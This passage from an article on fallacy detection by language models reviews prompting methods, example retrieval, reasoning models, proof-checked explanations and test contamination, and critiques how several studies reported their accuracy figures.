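With this method, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 18% to 78% on CLIMATE, from 36% to 86% on the COVID-19 claims and from 60% to 84% on Argotario. It rose far less on LOGIC (40% to 49%) and the propaganda news (32% to 40%).

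There are two reasons to be cautious about the big numbers. Every accuracy reported for the COVID-19 claims is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests a test set of about 14 texts, so the jump there would be from five correct answers to twelve. On LOGIC, the new method reached a macro F1 of 37, below the 50.4 that Pan and colleagues got from GPT-4 with their simple prompt.

On CLIMATE, GPT-4's accuracy was 72% when it received the three questions without a confidence ranking, and 31% when it received them with a random one. This result is odder, because if the questions themselves helped the model analyse the argument, a wrong ranking should not cut its accuracy by more than half.

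The printed prompts also tell the model that each text contains a fallacy, although four of the five datasets include a class for texts without one. As described, the method can help classify a fallacy but can't be used to detect whether a text contains one.

### Adding patterns and similar examples

*Beyond Logical Forms* gives the model typical patterns for each fallacy type instead of questions. Llama 3.3 70B first generated an explanation of why each LOGIC training example commits its fallacy. OpenAI's o4-mini then used all the examples and explanations for each type to generate patterns that keep function words and replace the content with letters. One pattern for the intentional fallacy is asserting that P is true because nobody has disproved it.

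All six models in the 2026 paper did better on LOGIC with the patterns, by 5.7 to 10.5 points, and GPT-4o was among those that gained most. The patterns come from LOGIC's own training texts, though, so they may partly teach the model how LOGIC's annotators use their labels. The tests of o4-mini on Reddit and the debates, some of whose results appeared earlier, show how much of the gain carries over and how other kinds of help compare:

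| Added to the prompt | Reddit, accuracy | Debates, accuracy | Debates, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the type names | 82.8 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Logical forms from a website | 84.7 | 70.7 | 59.5 |
| Patterns from LOGIC | 84.7 | 65.5 | 56.3 |
| The most similar labelled example of each type, from the same dataset | 81.9 | 81.7 | 70.4 |

The patterns had beaten the hand-written logical forms by nine points on LOGIC, but they did no better on either of these datasets. *Beyond Logical Forms* presents these tests as evidence that the patterns generalise. The results are better evidence that describing each fallacy type helps on the debates, and that the source of the description matters little.

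Similar examples made a much larger difference on the debates. Emotional language makes up 62.5% of that test set, so always choosing it would have come within five points of o4-mini's accuracy without examples. Giving o4-mini the most similar training text of each type raised its accuracy well above that level. The same method added nine points for GPT-4o on LOGIC, where randomly chosen examples added about one. In FadeIT, Fenu and Atzori gave GPT-5 similar posts as examples and got good results on rare types.

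A system that looks up labelled examples from the target dataset is no longer zero-shot. It also benefits if the test texts have near-copies in the training data, which is a risk with debate transcripts because some snippets occur more than once. In another FadeIT entry, *Label at FadeIT*, Labruna and Papadopulos (2026) had the open model Gemma-3-12B score each post for each fallacy type, and got their best results when a small trained network turned the scores into labels.

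Some of the answers still marked wrong on LOGIC are defensible. In one quiz item, a doctor defends a drug because the department has used it for years with satisfying results. LOGIC labels this irrelevant authority, while o4-mini's first choice was ad populum. When the researchers counted an answer as correct if any of o4-mini's top three choices matched the label, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 81.8%.

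In another item, a teaching assistant suggests a few extra points for students who finished a hard assignment, and the professor objects that giving everyone a perfect score would stop students from working. The professor's reply is a straw man. Four models had to work out the argument's form before naming the fallacy, and only o4-mini got it right. GPT-4.1-mini chose hasty generalization, Llama 3.3 false cause and Gemma 3 a deductive fallacy. All four summarized the argument reasonably, but only o4-mini included in its summary that the professor had exaggerated the proposal.

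### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, produce many intermediate steps before they answer, which might help more with fallacies than with most language tasks.

*Beyond Logical Forms* concludes that reasoning models were consistently superior, but its table doesn't support this. Given only the names of the fallacy types, o4-mini classified 61.7% of LOGIC's test texts correctly and DeepSeek-R1 62.7%. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also got 62.7%, and it was slightly ahead of both when all three received the patterns. The reasoning models beat three smaller models, but the difference in size could explain that.

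*Socrates or Smartypants* compares more closely related models. Its nine models from 2024 and early 2025 include DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking. The detection test mixes 502 fallacious joke posts from Reddit with 502 sound sentences from web pages. All nine models found nearly every fallacy but also flagged many sound sentences, and the reasoning models did this more often. DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, which are not reasoning models, had the best F1.

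For example, Claude 3.7 flagged a sentence advising beginners to start with a flat board. It labelled this an accident fallacy, which means applying a general rule to a case it doesn't fit, on the grounds that the advice was too general. The researchers suspect that reasoning models overanalyse and set too strict a standard for a sound sentence. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) is consistent with this, although it doesn't test fallacy detection. It found that reasoning models were nearly perfect where everyday inference follows textbook logic, but much further from everyday judgement where the two differ, which is relevant because most good arguments on a forum use everyday reasoning.

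The reasoning models scored better at naming the type of fallacy, but the scoring method explains part of this. A model could give several labels in order. The first label added 1 point if it was right and subtracted 1 if it was wrong, the second added or subtracted 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. A model that gave few labels therefore lost few points, and o3-mini, which gave the fewest, came first.

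A simpler measure is the share of correct labels that a model found, averaged over 11 fallacy types. On the Reddit posts, the reasoning model o3-mini found 38%, compared with 41% for GPT-4o, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found 47%, compared with 49% for DeepSeek-V3. Only Claude 3.7 did better with extended thinking, rising from 45% to 52%. All of these differences are uncertain because several of the types have only a handful of posts. They give little reason to expect that longer reasoning alone will solve the task.

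### Checking the explanations with a proof checker

A model can name the right fallacy for a bad reason. In *ForEx*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to catch such cases with Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A language model reads a text, proposes up to three fallacy types and explains each. Other steps translate the explanation into Lean code, and if the code doesn't compile, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tries to repair it up to four times.

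The researchers tested 15 model set-ups, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 107 passages from LogicClimate. Between 90% and 98% of the proposed labels came with an explanation that passed the check, but only 18% to 23% had a passing explanation and matched a human label.

The high pass rate means less than it seems to, because Lean checks only that the label follows from the rules and assumptions in the code. In the printed example, the text remarks that very strange things are happening on planet Earth. The Lean code contains a rule that vague evidence, an unspecific claim and a broad conclusion make a faulty generalization. It then assumes that the text has these three features and derives the label. The model supplied both the rule and the assumptions, and the proof would pass just as easily if "ad hominem" replaced "faulty generalization" throughout. Huang and colleagues acknowledge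 that a pass doesn't show that the code captures the meaning of the text.

The match rate is low partly because the models proposed more labels than the human annotators did. Most of the passages have a single human label, so a model that proposes three must get at least two wrong. GPT-5 proposed 290 labels, GPT-4o 236 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 227, and the percentages work out to 53 or 54 matches for each, or between 30% and 40% of the human labels. GPT-5 is newer and much stronger than GPT-4o but found no more of the human labels.

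The labels may be the obstacle. One passage states only that a man named Barrie now works for a climate institute in Canberra. Annotators labeled it intentional fallacy, but 14 of the 15 set-ups found no fallacy. Another passage reports that emissions of several pollutants in the United States fell by almost 70% between 1970 and 2014. Annotators labeled it ad hominem, but all 15 set-ups chose faulty generalization. The annotators read whole articles and may have had good reasons for both labels, but no model could infer those reasons from the passage.

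### Models from 2026

Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B seem to be the newest models in any published fallacy test. Singh and colleagues tested them in September 2026, along with the older Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave the models the same arguments they gave their encoder and asked for a fallacy type or "none", without step-by-step reasoning.

| Detector | Ordinary non-fallacious comments flagged | Sound arguments with a fallacy's scheme flagged |
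|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

Sonnet 5 and Qwen did much better than the encoder on the sound arguments that resemble fallacies. All three language models did worse than the encoder on ordinary comments, which matter more in practice because they are so common. On the forum imagined earlier, where 5% of arguments are fallacious, a detector with Sonnet 5's false-alarm rate of 24.1% would be right in only 18% of its flags even if it found every fallacy.

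Singh and colleagues conclude that the language models, like the encoder, recognise an argument's scheme without judging whether it is used soundly. They point out that when a model wrongly flagged an argument as fallacious, it nearly always chose the fallacy that matches the argument's scheme. This is weak evidence, because a model that judges soundness but sometimes errs would also choose the matching fallacy, labelling a sound appeal to an expert as a fallacious appeal to authority rather than a slippery slope.

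The results changed when the researchers used a second prompt, which asked only whether an argument was fallacious and not for the type of fallacy. All three models then flagged the sound arguments with a fallacy's scheme less often than the ordinary comments, by 8 points for Sonnet 5, 26 for Qwen and 33 for Haiku. A model judging soundness might well do this, since the generated arguments were careful and the ordinary comments were whatever people had written when asked to avoid a fallacy. The wording of the prompt therefore affects a language model's false alarms at least as much as the choice of model does.

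None of the three is among the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which no published fallacy test seems to cover. Sonnet 5 reacted to schemes less than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the weakness shrinks as models become more capable. But Qwen, a mid-size model, reacted to them less than Sonnet 5 did when asked for a type, so capability can't be the whole explanation. The strongest models may well do better, especially if they can reason before they answer, but the results so far aren't enough to estimate how much better.

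### Have the models already seen the answers?

Most fallacy datasets have been on the public internet for years, and language models train on internet text, so a model's training data may include a test item, or even its label. No study seems to have measured how often this happens with fallacy datasets. Singh and colleagues say their three models had never seen the benchmarks, but offer no evidence.

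The risk that a model saw the answers in training differs between datasets. LOGIC's items come from public quiz sites, where the answer often appears next to the question. The posts in *Socrates or Smartypants* are among the most popular in their forum, where other users may have explained the joke in the replies.

The scores show little sign of simple memorisation. GPT-4 reached only 50.4 on LOGIC, and a model that had memorised CoCoLoFa's labels would be unlikely to wrongly flag a quarter of its non-fallacious comments, as Sonnet 5 did. But a low score doesn't rule out overlap between the test and training data. Jin and colleagues merged several textbook fallacies into one label, so a model that had memorised the answer "slippery slope" from a quiz site would still be marked wrong, because the expected label is "faulty generalization".

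The simplest protection against memorised answers is to test on texts written after the model's training ended, or on unpublished labels. FadeIT's organisers withheld their test labels, and a prompted GPT-5 still had the best macro F1, which suggests that its strength on rare types doesn't come from memorisation.

Another option is to generate new texts with known faults. *Socrates or Smartypants* does this with Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Its rule for the fallacy of composition, for instance, requires a part with some property and a whole without it. Claude 3.7 supplies facts that fit the rule, such as a chimney that survives a fire when the building doesn't, and turns them into a faulty argument.

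Using a language model to generate test texts can give that model an advantage. Both versions of Claude 3.7 scored about 70% higher on the generated texts than on the Reddit posts, and the researchers suspect this is because Claude 3.7 had generated them. The model used to generate a test should therefore be left out of the evaluation.

A fair comparison would also choose each prompt using separate texts before the test, instead of reporting the best result from several prompts. It would test a trained classifier and several people on the same new texts, since a score of 50 could result from a poor model or poor labels. It would include sound arguments of the kinds that people mistake for fallacies, with enough of the surrounding discussion for a reader to tell the difference.
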